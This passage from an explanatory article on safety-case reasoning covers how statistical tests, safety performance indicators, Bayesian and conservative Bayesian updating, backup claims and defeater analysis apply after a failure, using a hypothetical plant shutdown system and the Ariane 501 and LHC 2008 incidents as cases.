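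Before counting "not rejected" in a system's favour, the owner should calculate how likely the test was to detect a system with a failure rate of, say, five or ten times the bound. With the cut-off of six failures in 2,000 demands, the test detects 93 per cent of systems at five times the bound, but only about 21 per cent of those at twice the bound.

### Safety performance indicators and UL 4600

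UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires manufacturers to keep testing their safety cases against operating data, using safety performance indicators (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a metric based on measurements, with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. For example, a camera's rate of missed detections is a metric that becomes an SPI once engineers work out how many misses the car can tolerate, given its other sensors, and tie that limit to a claim.

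Koopman and Kane write that when the metric crosses the threshold, the associated claim "has been falsified" and the safety case needs updating. But in a note to the same article, they say that if the budget is one incident per 100 million kilometres, an incident in one vehicle does not necessarily invalidate the safety case. The manufacturer has to look at the history of the whole fleet to see whether the incident was the one the budget allows or part of a trend.

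These statements are consistent if an incident is not itself an SPI violation. An incident adds one to the fleet's count, and a violation occurs only when that count crosses the threshold. A manufacturer that sets the threshold carelessly could make a single incident a violation. If the threshold is the budgeted rate, a fleet that has its first incident after 10 million kilometres is at ten times the budget and has violated the SPI. Yet a fleet whose true rate equals the budget has almost a 10 per cent chance of an incident by then, and a 26 per cent chance of two or more by 100 million kilometres.

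The threshold should therefore depend on how far the fleet has driven. At the 5 per cent level, if the record is tested only once, it takes two incidents in 10 million kilometres to reject the budgeted rate, four in 100 million, or sixteen in a billion. Under such a threshold, "falsified" means that the record meets a stated rule for rejecting the claim, although the claim might still be true. A violation refutes the claim outright only if the claim is about the record itself, for instance that the fleet will have fewer than four incidents in its first 100 million kilometres.

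A cautious manufacturer might prefer an earlier alarm. The owner of the shutdown system could set the threshold at two failures in 2,000 demands, where the record no longer supports the claim, since the owner bears the burden of proof anyway. A violation would then mean only that the claim needs more evidence. About 59 per cent of systems with a failure rate exactly at the bound would trigger this alarm, so it would be misleading to call each alarm a falsification. The safety case should define what a violation of each SPI means, because readers can't tell from the threshold alone.

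*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (SPIs), by Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), says that a violated SPI means its claim is false, but that a claim can also be false without a violation, because SPIs don't catch every problem. A failure-rate SPI, however, can also be violated by chance when its claim is true. A manufacturer with 100 independent SPIs, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at a review, should expect about five false alarms at that review even if every claim is true. Ratiu and colleagues are more worried about missed problems, and propose monitoring the SPIs themselves. One of their checks looks for system-level losses that no lower-level SPI gave warning of.

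Low-level SPIs also help when the system has not operated enough to test the main claim. UL 4600 does not accept counts of past accidents alone, and also requires indicators that can warn of future ones. Koopman (2020), in *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)*, imagines a design that assumes one network packet in a million is lost, when the car in the field loses one in ten. Two lost packets among the first twenty would be enough to reject the assumption, since the chance of this would be less than one in a billion if the assumption were true. In another example, a car has two redundant computers. Each is supposed to fail once a year, but one fails every ten minutes. The car may drive all day without trouble because the other computer takes over, so a count of accidents would not reveal the failures.

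A component can fail more often than assumed without endangering the main claim. In *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, Jaradat and Punnekkat calculate how much more often. Their example is a factory vehicle that may fail to detect obstacles at most once in 10 million hours. Its calculated rate is about 0.7 failures in 10 million hours. They use the margin between the two to set a maximum failure rate for each critical component, holding the other components' rates fixed. If a component exceeds its maximum, engineers revisit the parts of the safety argument that depend on it.

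For the vehicle's control system, the assumed rate is 4 failures in 10 trillion hours, and the maximum allowed rate is about eight and a half times higher. A thousand vehicles running day and night for ten years would accumulate about 88 million hours. At the maximum rate, the chance of one or more failures in that time would be about 1 in 3,000. A single failure would therefore be strong evidence that the system exceeds the maximum rate, but ten years without a failure would be almost no evidence that the system stays within it.

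## Updating confidence in the bound after a failure

Bayesian assessors try to calculate the probability that the system meets the bound, which neither the rejection test nor the recalculated upper bound provides. They start from a prior (the probabilities they gave the possible failure rates before the tests). After a failure, they update the probability that the system meets the bound instead of accepting or rejecting the bound. The new probability may be close to the old one.

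### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H once someone has learned the evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

The rule is easier to use with odds, which compare the probability of H with the probability that H is false:

odds on H after E = odds on H before E × P(E given H) / P(E given not H)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Evidence supports H if the ratio is above 1 and counts against H if it is below 1.

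Rushby's *Must Assurance be Indefeasible?* gives illustrative figures for a software test. If the test oracle is sound, a correct system always passes and an incorrect one passes 5 per cent of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises confidence that the system is correct from 50 to 95 per cent. If the oracle is bad, a correct system passes 50 per cent of the time and an incorrect one 30 per cent, so the ratio is about 1.7 and a pass raises confidence from 50 to only 63 per cent.

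If the oracle is sound, a correct system never fails a test, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of zero. It reduces the odds that the system is correct to zero, whatever they were before. This is modus tollens, and Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, therefore treats falsification as the limiting case of Bayesian updating. With the bad oracle, a failed test lowers confidence only from 50 to 42 per cent.

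### The shutdown system with a uniform prior

Suppose the owner's assessor considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally probable before the tests. This uniform prior looks neutral, but it gives the bound of 1 in 1,000 a probability of only 0.001, because the rates that satisfy it make up a thousandth of the range. After *n* demands with *k* failures, the probability of the bound is

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>0.001</sup> *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup> d*p* / ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup> d*p*

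For 3,000 failure-free tests, this is 1 − 0.999<sup>3,001</sup>, or 95 per cent. The table shows how that figure changes with 2,000 subsequent demands in the plant.

| Failures in the field | Likelihood ratio for the bound | Confidence in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 | 99% |
| 1 | 1.24 | 96% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 88% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 74% |
| 6 | 0.016 | 24% |

With this prior, the probabilities nearly equal the confidence levels the testers would calculate from the same record, but with other priors the two can differ greatly.

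Confidence in the bound rises from 95 to 96 per cent over the period in the plant, despite the failure, because one failure in 2,000 demands is 1.24 times as probable if the bound is true as if it is false, given what the tests had already shown. The failure itself lowered confidence. A single failed demand can never raise confidence in an upper bound, since it is always more probable at a high failure rate than at a low one. If the failure came on the first demand, confidence dropped from 95 to 80 per cent and then recovered to 96 over the next 1,999 successes. An assessor who updates only on the failure will stop at 80 per cent. If the failure came on the last demand, confidence had climbed to 99.3 per cent before dropping to 96. The order makes no difference to the final figure.

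Other figures got worse over the same period. The average failure rate, weighted by the assessor's probabilities, rose from 1 in 3,002 to 1 in 2,501. The chance of completing the next 2,000 demands without a failure fell from 60 to 51 per cent. The failure made very low rates less credible, while the successes made rates above 1 in 1,000 less credible, and only the second change matters for the bound. Confidence in the bound does not rise under every prior. If the assessor had favoured low rates from the start, with a density proportional to 1/√*p*, confidence would have fallen from 98.6 to 98.1 per cent.

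Some engineers want any violation to reduce confidence. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a deliberately non-Bayesian rule that does this. Each claim has degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. The rule first pools new evidence with old, which reduces the uncertainty, and then moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the violations. They tested it on a simulated car that has to recognise traffic cones at roadworks. A video frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. Belief fell promptly when the car missed several cones and recovered slowly afterwards.

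That behaviour is sensible for an alarm but less suitable for a failure-rate bound, because even a system that fails half as often as the bound allows would incur the penalty each time it failed.

### A claim that one failure does refute

A second assessor has studied how the engineers developed the software. She gives a probability of 0.9 that it has no faults and 0.1 that its failure rate is 1 in 500 demands. (We assume for now that the hardware never fails.) Software without faults is certain to pass the tests, while software that fails once in 500 demands has a 0.25 per cent chance of passing all 3,000. After the tests, her confidence in the bound is therefore 99.97 per cent, or odds of more than 3,600 to 1. Then the system fails once. Software without faults cannot fail, so the failure rate must be 1 in 500, and her confidence in the bound falls to zero.

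In *Must Assurance be Indefeasible?*, Rushby uses the same kind of prior to explain how aviation can trust software to survive the whole operating life of an aircraft type, some hundreds of millions of flight hours, when nobody can test it for that long. If *p*<sub>nf</sub> is the probability that the software is nonfaulty, and *p* is its failure rate if it is faulty, then the probability of surviving *n* independent demands is

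*p*<sub>nf</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>nf</sub>)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The first term does not depend on *n*, so an assessor who is 90 per cent sure that the software has no faults can promise at least a 90 per cent chance of survival over any period. Rushby does not think this is enough, because regulators who approve ten aircraft types on this basis should expect one to have faulty software. The second term must therefore also be well above zero, although it shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. His answer, which he credits to Strigini and Povyakalo, is to predict only a short period ahead. Flight tests give enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and experience from those months gives enough for the next six.

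Once the software fails, *p*<sub>nf</sub> is zero and the first term disappears. The failure lowers the second assessor's estimate of the system's chance of surviving 2,000 demands from 99.97 per cent after the tests to 0.998<sup>2,000</sup>, or 1.8 per cent.

So a probabilistic safety case can contain a claim that a single event refutes. "The software is probably free of faults" gives a high probability to the hypothesis that the software has no faults, and one software failure would refute that hypothesis. We can be only as confident in the refutation as we are that the software failed. At a real plant, a stuck valve could have caused the late stop, or the recorder could be wrong, and neither would count against the software.

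A failure can refute the claim of no faults without refuting the bound. Costa describes a prior that the British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1939 for universal laws. It puts half the probability on an exception never occurring and spreads the other half evenly over all possible rates of exceptions. Applied to the shutdown system, it makes "never fails" 3,001/3,002 probable after the tests, again about 99.97 per cent. One failure in the plant reduces this to zero too, but confidence in the bound is still 96 per cent after the 2,000 demands, because the remaining half is the uniform prior. The second assessor lost the bound along with the claim of no faults only because she had given no probability to failure rates between zero and one in 500 demands.

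### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors could defend a complete prior distribution. Bishop and colleagues observed in 2011 that experts find it hard to give even one or two points on it, such as 99 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. Their remedy, conservative Bayesian inference, is to ask assessors only for the beliefs they can justify, then find the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer.

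Being 99 per cent confident that a system's failure rate is no worse than 1 in 100,000 does not justify treating 1 in 1,000 as certain, though people have informally reasoned this way. The worst prior that fits this belief puts 99 per cent of the probability on a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 and 1 per cent on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1 in 100, which is ten times worse than 1 in 1,000.

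The result is less severe after some successful operation, because a system that always fails would not have survived the first demand. Suppose an assessor will commit only to a probability of 0.9 that the software has no faults, and the software passes all 3,000 tests. The worst prior for the next 3,000 demands then assigns the remaining 0.1 to a failure rate of about 1 in 4,200, because a much worse system would probably have failed in testing and a much better one would probably survive the next 3,000 demands. Even with this prior, the system has a 97 per cent chance of surviving them. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who had no prior opinion, could claim only a 50 per cent chance.

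*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that no single prior is the most cautious for every purpose. For the shutdown system, the prior that is worst for predicting survival puts the 0.1 on a rate of 1 in 4,200. That rate satisfies the owner's bound, so this prior makes the bound certain. To be cautious about the bound, the assessor should put the 0.1 on a rate just above 1 in 1,000, which gives 99.5 per cent confidence in the bound after the tests. The second assessor's choice of 1 in 500 was therefore not the most cautious either.

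Most work on the method has assumed a record without failures. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the general case, where the record can contain any mixture of successes and failures. An assessor divides the possible failure rates into ranges, gives each range a probability, and calculates the lowest chance of surviving the next *m* demands. They prove that the prior giving this lowest chance always puts all of each range's probability on a single rate, and derive equations that locate those rates.

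The table gives some of their results for how many demands a system must complete to show a 99 per cent chance of surviving 46 more. The totals include the failures. The conservative assessor assigns the same probabilities as the uniform prior to three ranges of failure rate (up to 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000) but assumes nothing about how the probability is distributed within each range.

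| Failures in the record | Demands needed with a uniform prior | Demands needed with the worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

A cautious assessment requires ten times as much testing if the record contains no failures, and between five and six times as much if it contains one or two. These figures assume that nobody has repaired the software, or that the repair made no difference.

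If the assessor uses only two ranges, the guaranteed chance of survival after a failure is zero, however many successes there have been. The worst prior puts the probability of the lower range on a failure rate of exactly zero and the probability of the upper range on a rate close to 1. Thousands of successes would be very unlikely at a rate close to 1, but the failure rules out a rate of zero, the only alternative in this prior, so Bayes' rule gives the high rate all the probability.

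Salako and Muhammad expect readers to find this too conservative, and call that reaction misguided. In their view, the method is only as pessimistic as the assessor's stated beliefs allow, and an assessor who dislikes the result needs evidence for a different belief. The beliefs used here lack a middle range, meaning some probability that the software is very good but not perfect. Adding one keeps the guarantee above zero after a failure and lets it grow with further successes, though never beyond (1 − *y*)<sup>*m*</sup>, where *y* is the upper end of the middle range. If *y* is 1 in 100,000, an assessor can eventually guarantee up to a 90 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 demands. If *y* is 1 in 1,000, the limit is about 1 in 22,000. In the table's example, if the middle range extended above about 1 in 4,600, the 99 per cent target could never be met after one failure.

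Their defence seems mathematically right. In practice, though, the assessor has to write down the middle range and the evidence for it before the incident, because adding the range afterwards to fit the record would use the same record twice.

### Backup claims

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, calls evidence of this kind a backup claim, meaning one that the assessor could still make if the main claim were wrong. For example, the main claim might be that the probability of an accident is at most 10<sup>−7</sup>, while other facts show that it is at most 10<sup>−4</sup> even if the main claim is wrong. Those other facts would be superfluous if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see them, and Strigini thinks they are right to.

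His reasoning starts from the chance that the main claim is wrong. Suppose that 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10<sup>−7</sup> per flight, but 10 per cent turn out much worse, at 10<sup>−2</sup>. A passenger on a new model who knows nothing else about it accepts a risk of up to

0.9 × 10<sup>−7</sup> + 0.1 × 10<sup>−2</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−3</sup>

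Almost all of this risk comes from the second term. If the manufacturer proved a bound of 10<sup>−9</sup> instead of 10<sup>−7</sup>, with the same 90 per cent confidence, the passenger would be barely any safer on this calculation. A backup claim of 10<sup>−4</sup> that held for all the bad models would reduce the risk a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000.

A backup claim is most useful early on, when the operating record is short, because a long run of safe flights rules out the high failure rates anyway. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini consider an assessor who has 80 per cent confidence in a bound of 10<sup>−5</sup> and no backup claim. The worst-case risk starts at about 1 in 5 per demand and falls to 1 in 10,000 only after 1,000 accident-free demands. In *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk* (2023), they recommend having several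 backup claims and making each more certain by studying evidence about the particular system.

Bayes' rule extends this analysis from failure-free operation to accidents. Suppose the airliner crashes on its first flight, and the bad models all have an accident probability of 10<sup>−2</sup>. The probability of the main claim falls from 90 per cent to less than 1 in 10,000, and the risk on the next flight is about 1 in 100. If the bad models instead have an accident probability of 10<sup>−4</sup>, because the backup claim is true of them, the probability of the main claim still falls below 1 per cent, but the risk on the next flight is only about 1 in 10,000. Even though the main claim is now probably false, the regulator can use the backup claim to estimate roughly how dangerous the aircraft is and decide whether to ground the fleet.

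To do this, the backup claim has to be nearly certain. Suppose that 9 per cent of all models meet only the backup claim, and another 1 per cent fail that too and crash once in 100 flights. A crash is a hundred times as probable for a model in the second group as for one in the first, so after a crash on the first flight there is a 92 per cent chance that the backup claim is also false. The backup claim also has to rest on different evidence from the original claim. If one hazard analysis supports both and an accident reveals a hazard that the analysts missed, both claims are in doubt.

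A weaker figure also helps only if the rest of the plant can tolerate it. The software-based protection system at Sizewell B originally had to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues recount that, before the plant opened, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant's safety case found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because the simpler hardwired system could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the revised figure, so the plant could open without support for the original claim. Statistical testing after the reactor was licensed supported the revised figure at a high confidence level.

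### Objections to putting a probability on the bound

The most common complaint is that the updated confidence depends on the prior. After one failure in 5,000 demands, the first assessor's confidence in the bound was 96 per cent and the second's was zero. The usual reply, that evidence eventually overwhelms the prior, holds to some extent for the shutdown system. An assessor who was sure that the rate was at most 1 in 100, and considered all such rates equally probable, would begin with 10 per cent confidence in the bound instead of 0.1 per cent, but would reach the same 95 per cent after the tests. However, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, point out that this reply depends on having plenty of failure data, which safety-critical systems do not produce.

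Some supporters of the method are cautious for this reason. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat probabilistic assessment as one of four ways to judge a safety case, alongside examining its logic, its response to challenges and its residual risks. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), they would use it mainly for less critical systems and would be wary of absolute figures because the inputs are subjective. Conservative Bayesian inference is a better response to this subjectivity than waiting for more data. It gives the lowest confidence in the bound that someone with the stated beliefs could hold, but it cannot settle disputes about those beliefs.

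Another objection is that a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the likelihood ratio. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against giving a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. The uniform prior breaks the rule because it gives zero probability to a system that never fails, so no length of clean record could persuade an assessor who uses it that the system never fails. The second assessor broke the rule by giving zero probability to every rate except 0 and 1 in 500.

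Breaking the rule can produce false reassurance as well as false alarm. Suppose the earlier airliner, with a 90 per cent chance of an accident rate of 10<sup>−7</sup> and a 10 per cent chance of 10<sup>−2</sup>, crashes on flight 1,001 after 1,000 safe flights. An aircraft that crashes once in 100 flights would almost never last that long, so Bayes' rule leaves the assessor 68 per cent confident in 10<sup>−7</sup>. This result is absurd, because a rate of 1 in 1,000 would make the record more than 800 times as probable as either rate on the assessor's list. If the assessor had moved one percentage point of probability from the bad rate to 1 in 1,000 before the first flight, confidence in 10<sup>−7</sup> would have fallen to about 2 per cent after the crash. A backup claim is useful here too, because it puts an intermediate rate on the list before any failure.

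Adding rates to the list doesn't help if demands are not independent or the failure rate is not constant, because every hypothesis so far has assumed both. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) recommends building such doubts into the assessment. It adopts the statistician David Draper's idea of replacing a doubtful model with a broader one that includes it as a special case, and also requires the result to be conservative. If the first assessor gives a probability of 1 per cent to the extreme case that Salako and Zhao describe, in which the result of the first test determines all the others, confidence in the bound after 3,000 clean tests is 6 per cent instead of 95. The drop is so large because the uniform prior gives bad systems a high probability. An assessor with better grounds for expecting a good system would lose much less confidence.

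Zhao and colleagues use a set of priors instead of one, which makes a surprise visible without naming its cause in advance. Suppose the assessor expects a failure rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,000, and considers this opinion worth as much as 1,000 to 10,000 observed demands. One failure in the plant's 2,000 demands fits that opinion, and the interval for the expected rate narrows slightly, to between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 2,000. Six failures conflict with it, and the interval becomes about four times as wide as it was at the start, from about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 460. A single prior would have given one number in each case, with nothing to show that six failures were a surprise.

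The wider interval is a reason to distrust the assumptions, but it doesn't show which one is false. The plant may be sending the system demands that the testers never imagined, or someone may have changed the software, and the assessor would get the same interval either way. No prior can give a probability to an explanation that nobody has thought of. An assessor can at most reserve some probability beforehand for "none of the above", but to update it with Bayes' rule, they would still have to estimate how probable the record would be if none of the listed explanations were true.

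## Finding which premise the incident broke

The owner has to look at how the system failed, as well as how often, to find out which assumption is false. Suppose the shutdown system has failed once in its 2,000 demands, which is well within the bound of 1 in 1,000. Investigators find that the plant stopped late because a pressure sensor had frozen, and that the testers worked indoors and never tested the system in frost. The owner had assumed that the system fails at the same rate per demand in the plant as in testing, and no longer has a reason to believe that for frosty days.

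### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters after an incident

Both of Pollock's kinds of defeater apply here. The late stop adds one failure to the count, which makes it a rebutting defeater, though a weak one. Its cause is an undercutting defeater because it is a reason to doubt that the clean tests are evidence about frosty days. The lack of cold tests does not by itself show that the system fails too often.

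*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous safety cases, uses both terms but broadens undercutting to include evidence that is merely too weak for the confidence required. It also compares defeaters to hazards and recommends that engineers search for ways the argument could be wrong as deliberately as they search for ways the system could fail, partly to counter confirmation bias.

Eliminative argumentation is a method in which engineers gain confidence by removing doubts one at a time. According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), attacks on the evidence are called undermining defeaters in this method, and only attacks on the inference are called undercutting. The distinction affects how much work the owner has to repeat. If someone had disconnected the failure alarm during the tests, the record of 3,000 clean demands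 would be unreliable and the testers would have to start again. The frost doesn't make that record unreliable, so the owner can still use it for warm days and add tests in the cold.

Engineers can also mark on a diagram which part of the argument failed. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes an extension for doing this in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing safety cases. An engineer attaches a challenge to part of the argument and, if the challenge succeeds, marks the affected link as defeated.

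### Whether the rate is too high and whether a premise is false

The owner has to ask separately whether the record justifies rejecting the bound and whether the incident exposed a false premise. The table gives an example and a response for each combination of answers.

| | No false premise found | A premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Record does not reject the bound** | One failure in 2,000 demands, from a relay that stuck at random. The tests used the same relays. *Log the failure, recalculate the bound and keep the argument.* | One failure in 2,000 demands, from a frozen sensor. Nobody tested in frost. *Stop relying on the figure in frost, test in the cold and look for other untested conditions.* |
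| **Record rejects the bound** | Six failures in 2,000 demands, all from relays that stuck at random. *Withdraw the figure, improve the system and keep looking for a false premise.* | Six failures in 2,000 demands, all since a software update. *Withdraw the figure, stop using the update and treat it as untested.* |

Six relay failures in the plant after a clean test run should make the owner suspicious, even if nobody has found a false premise. If relays failed at the same rate in the tests and the plant, there would be only a 0.4 per cent chance of all six failures happening in the plant. The plant may be hotter than the test room, for instance, or its relays may come from a worse batch.

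The owner shouldn't wait for the explanation before acting, because the number of failures is enough to justify action. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 over battery problems, which Rushby cites as an extreme example of regulators' response to faults that appear in service.

A false premise is easiest to miss when the failure rate is within the bound, because no indicator that counts failures will raise an alarm. The Bayesian assessor with the uniform prior will even report that confidence has risen from 95 to 96 per cent. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 demands came in frost, and the system failed on one of them. The 3,000 tests are no longer evidence about such demands, so the owner has only those 100. They support a bound of about 1 in 21 for frosty days, nearly fifty times higher than the one in the safety case. Rushby holds that weak evidence lowers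 confidence by an amount that assessors can manage with probabilities, but that a missed defeater makes confidence collapse, which is roughly what has happened here for frosty days.

Waiting for more failures would not help much. If the system fails on 2 per cent of frosty demands and on no others, its overall failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, and it has less than a 2 per cent chance of reaching six failures in 2,000 demands. Engineers would probably never have grounds to reject the bound from the failure record, even though the failure rate on frosty days is twenty times the bound. At a second plant further north, with frost on half its demands, the same equipment would fail on 1 in 100 demands.

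### A procedure for finding the false premise

The owner begins by listing the premises. For the failure rate, these are the inductive lines of the argument and the sampling assumptions behind them. Rushby's *Assurance and Assurance Cases* has a shorter list for the system itself:

- The requirements satisfy the customer's intent.
- The assumptions correctly describe the world.
- The specification satisfies the requirements, given the assumptions.
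- The implementation satisfies the specification, given the assumptions.

Rushby calls any violation of these claims a fault, and by his definition a system without faults cannot fail. The software on the Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw met its specification, so investigators could rule out the implementation and look at the other three claims.

As Duhem pointed out, the failure alone doesn't show which premise is false, but its details can make some premises more doubtful than others. For each premise, the owner asks whether an incident like this one would be less surprising if the premise were false than if it were true. If frost made no difference, the single failure would have had only a 5 per cent chance of falling on one of the frosty demands. If frost freezes the sensors, a failure on a frosty demand is unsurprising. The incident therefore casts doubt on the premise that frost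 doesn't matter. It gives no reason to doubt that the testers recorded their results honestly, because a frozen sensor is no more likely in a plant whose testers lied.

This question makes it easy to suspect the wrong premise. If investigators check the failure for 20 unrelated conditions, each present on 5 per cent of demands, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will be present by coincidence. They might find that the plant failed in frost, on the first of the month, or with a trainee on duty. An unusual detail therefore justifies investigating a premise, but not yet rejecting it.

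Engineers can then test the suspected premises with evidence that doesn't come from the incident. For example, they can chill a sensor in a laboratory and simulate 300 demands. If the system fails on six of them, frost alone accounts for a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 in the plant, which is the entire rate the bound allows. If it never fails, frosty demands have a failure rate of at most 1 in 100 at 95 per cent confidence, so they add at most 1 in 2,000 to the overall rate. The owner would then have to consider another cause.

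When many premises could be false, investigators have to choose which to check first. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends starting with the most significant defeaters, including any that appear after deployment. It treats a safety case as incomplete until the team has dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. If the owner of the shutdown system checks every suspect premise and finds none at fault, chance remains a plausible explanation for one failure in 2,000 demands.

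### Ariane 501 and the wrong trajectory

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) reports that the two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement, one a backup for the other, had shut down almost simultaneously.

The units were practically the same as those on Ariane 4, particularly in their software. They still ran an alignment routine that Ariane 5 did not need after lift-off. On Ariane 4, the routine had made it possible to resume a countdown quickly after a late hold. It converted a number related to horizontal velocity into an integer, and because Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, the number became too large to convert. The specification required the computer to shut down after any such error, and both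 computers did.

Random hardware faults would almost never stop two working units at the same moment. The timing therefore pointed to a false premise, that an identical backup would survive whatever stopped the first unit. The Board found that Ariane's engineers habitually planned only for random hardware failures. An identical backup is a sensible protection against those, but it does not help against a design error in the software that both units run.

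The engineers had also assumed that the number could not get too large. They had identified seven variables whose conversion might cause an error, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. Ariane 4's good record was still accurate after the explosion, but it didn't cover flights on Ariane 5's trajectory.

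The Board had independent evidence for its explanation. Searchers recovered both units around the launch pad, and investigators read the details of the error from the units' memories. They also reproduced the failure in simulation and found that the code was consistent with it.

In 2020, Thierry Coq wrote on an engineers' mailing list that the flight had disproved any probabilistic approach to software that did not start from a failure frequency of 1. Ladkin replied that he had no idea what this meant. The conditions that caused the failure were certain to arise during the launch, so he didn't see what probability had to do with it.

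Peter Bishop (2020), of Adelard, defended the probabilistic approach. He wrote that statistical tests should use a realistic profile, and that a simulator with an Ariane 5 launch profile would have crashed on its first run. If engineers then fixed the bug and ran 300 simulated launches without a failure, they could claim a failure probability of at most 1 in 100 with 95 per cent confidence. This would show that any remaining bugs were unlikely to matter on a realistic flight, but not that the software was free of them.

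Bishop seems to be right that the explosion discredits the use of Ariane 4's record for Ariane 5, but not statistical testing. Coq's remark can also be read sensibly, as close to the Board's advice to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. A run of 300 launches without failure is one way to get from that assumption to a useful bound.

The simulator must contain the real equipment, however. Ariane's engineers simulated many complete Ariane 5 flights, but with software models in place of the two units. They had planned to include the real units and changed their minds in 1992. Three hundred clean runs of those simulations would have given the same figure of 1 in 100, and the rocket would still have exploded.

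### The collider and the worst case

On 19 September 2008, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was testing the power supply to the magnets of its new Large Hadron Collider, with no beam running, when a faulty electrical connection between two magnets failed and produced an arc. The arc punctured the vessel holding the liquid helium that cooled the magnets. Helium rushed into the surrounding vacuum enclosure faster than the relief devices could release it, and the pressure pushed magnets off their supports. CERN's *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008) lists 53 magnets for removal from the tunnel.

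The engineers had designed for a "maximum credible incident", the largest helium release judged believable in the risk analysis. Chorowski reports in *Update of the cryogenic risk analysis following the 19 September 2008 incident* that the actual flow was about ten times larger. The calculation of how much helium the relief devices could handle may have been correct. But the conclusion that they would protect the enclosure also needed the premise that no release would exceed the assumed maximum, and one larger release was enough to refute that premise. CERN would have needed to count failures only if it had claimed that larger releases were rare.

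*The Sector 3-4 incident at the LHC* (Lebrun, 2009) separates the causes in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back through the events that led to it. One branch leads to a connection without proper soldering and the lack of a sensitive way to detect its abnormal resistance. Another leads to relief devices that were too small because of the worst case assumed in their design. Repairing only the connection would have left the relief devices too small for another large release, whatever caused it. Lebrun therefore lists separate corrective measures for each branch.

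CERN could not examine the connection that failed, because the arc had destroyed it, and accepted that the precise origin of the fault would always be speculative. Its engineers reproduced similar defects in the laboratory by departing from the assembly procedure. They also developed sensitive ways to measure resistance and used them on other sectors of the collider. They found no other bad connections among those made in the tunnel, but two joints inside magnets from the factory had a resistance far outside the expected range. Both magnets had reached full performance in their individual tests and in the power tests of their sectors. A magnet could therefore pass those tests with an abnormal joint, so the fact that other magnets had passed was weaker evidence that their joints were sound than it had seemed.

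There had also been a warning, which analysts found only after the incident. *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (2016) reports that temperature data from a few days earlier showed a steady rise of up to 0.04 degrees in the part of the collider that later failed. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, treats the incident as a case of observation correcting a model, but would prefer laboratories to learn from anomalies and near misses rather than from damage.

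The collider's engineers then chose a new worst case, in which all three helium lines in a connection rupture. *LHC* (2009) gives its peak flow as 40 kilograms a second. This worst case is a better premise than a figure that merely exceeds the flow in the last accident, because other engineers can check whether anything worse than three ruptured lines is physically possible.

### Challenger and the eroded seals

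The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint. On earlier flights, gas had leaked past some of the O-rings and eroded others, but every shuttle had come back.

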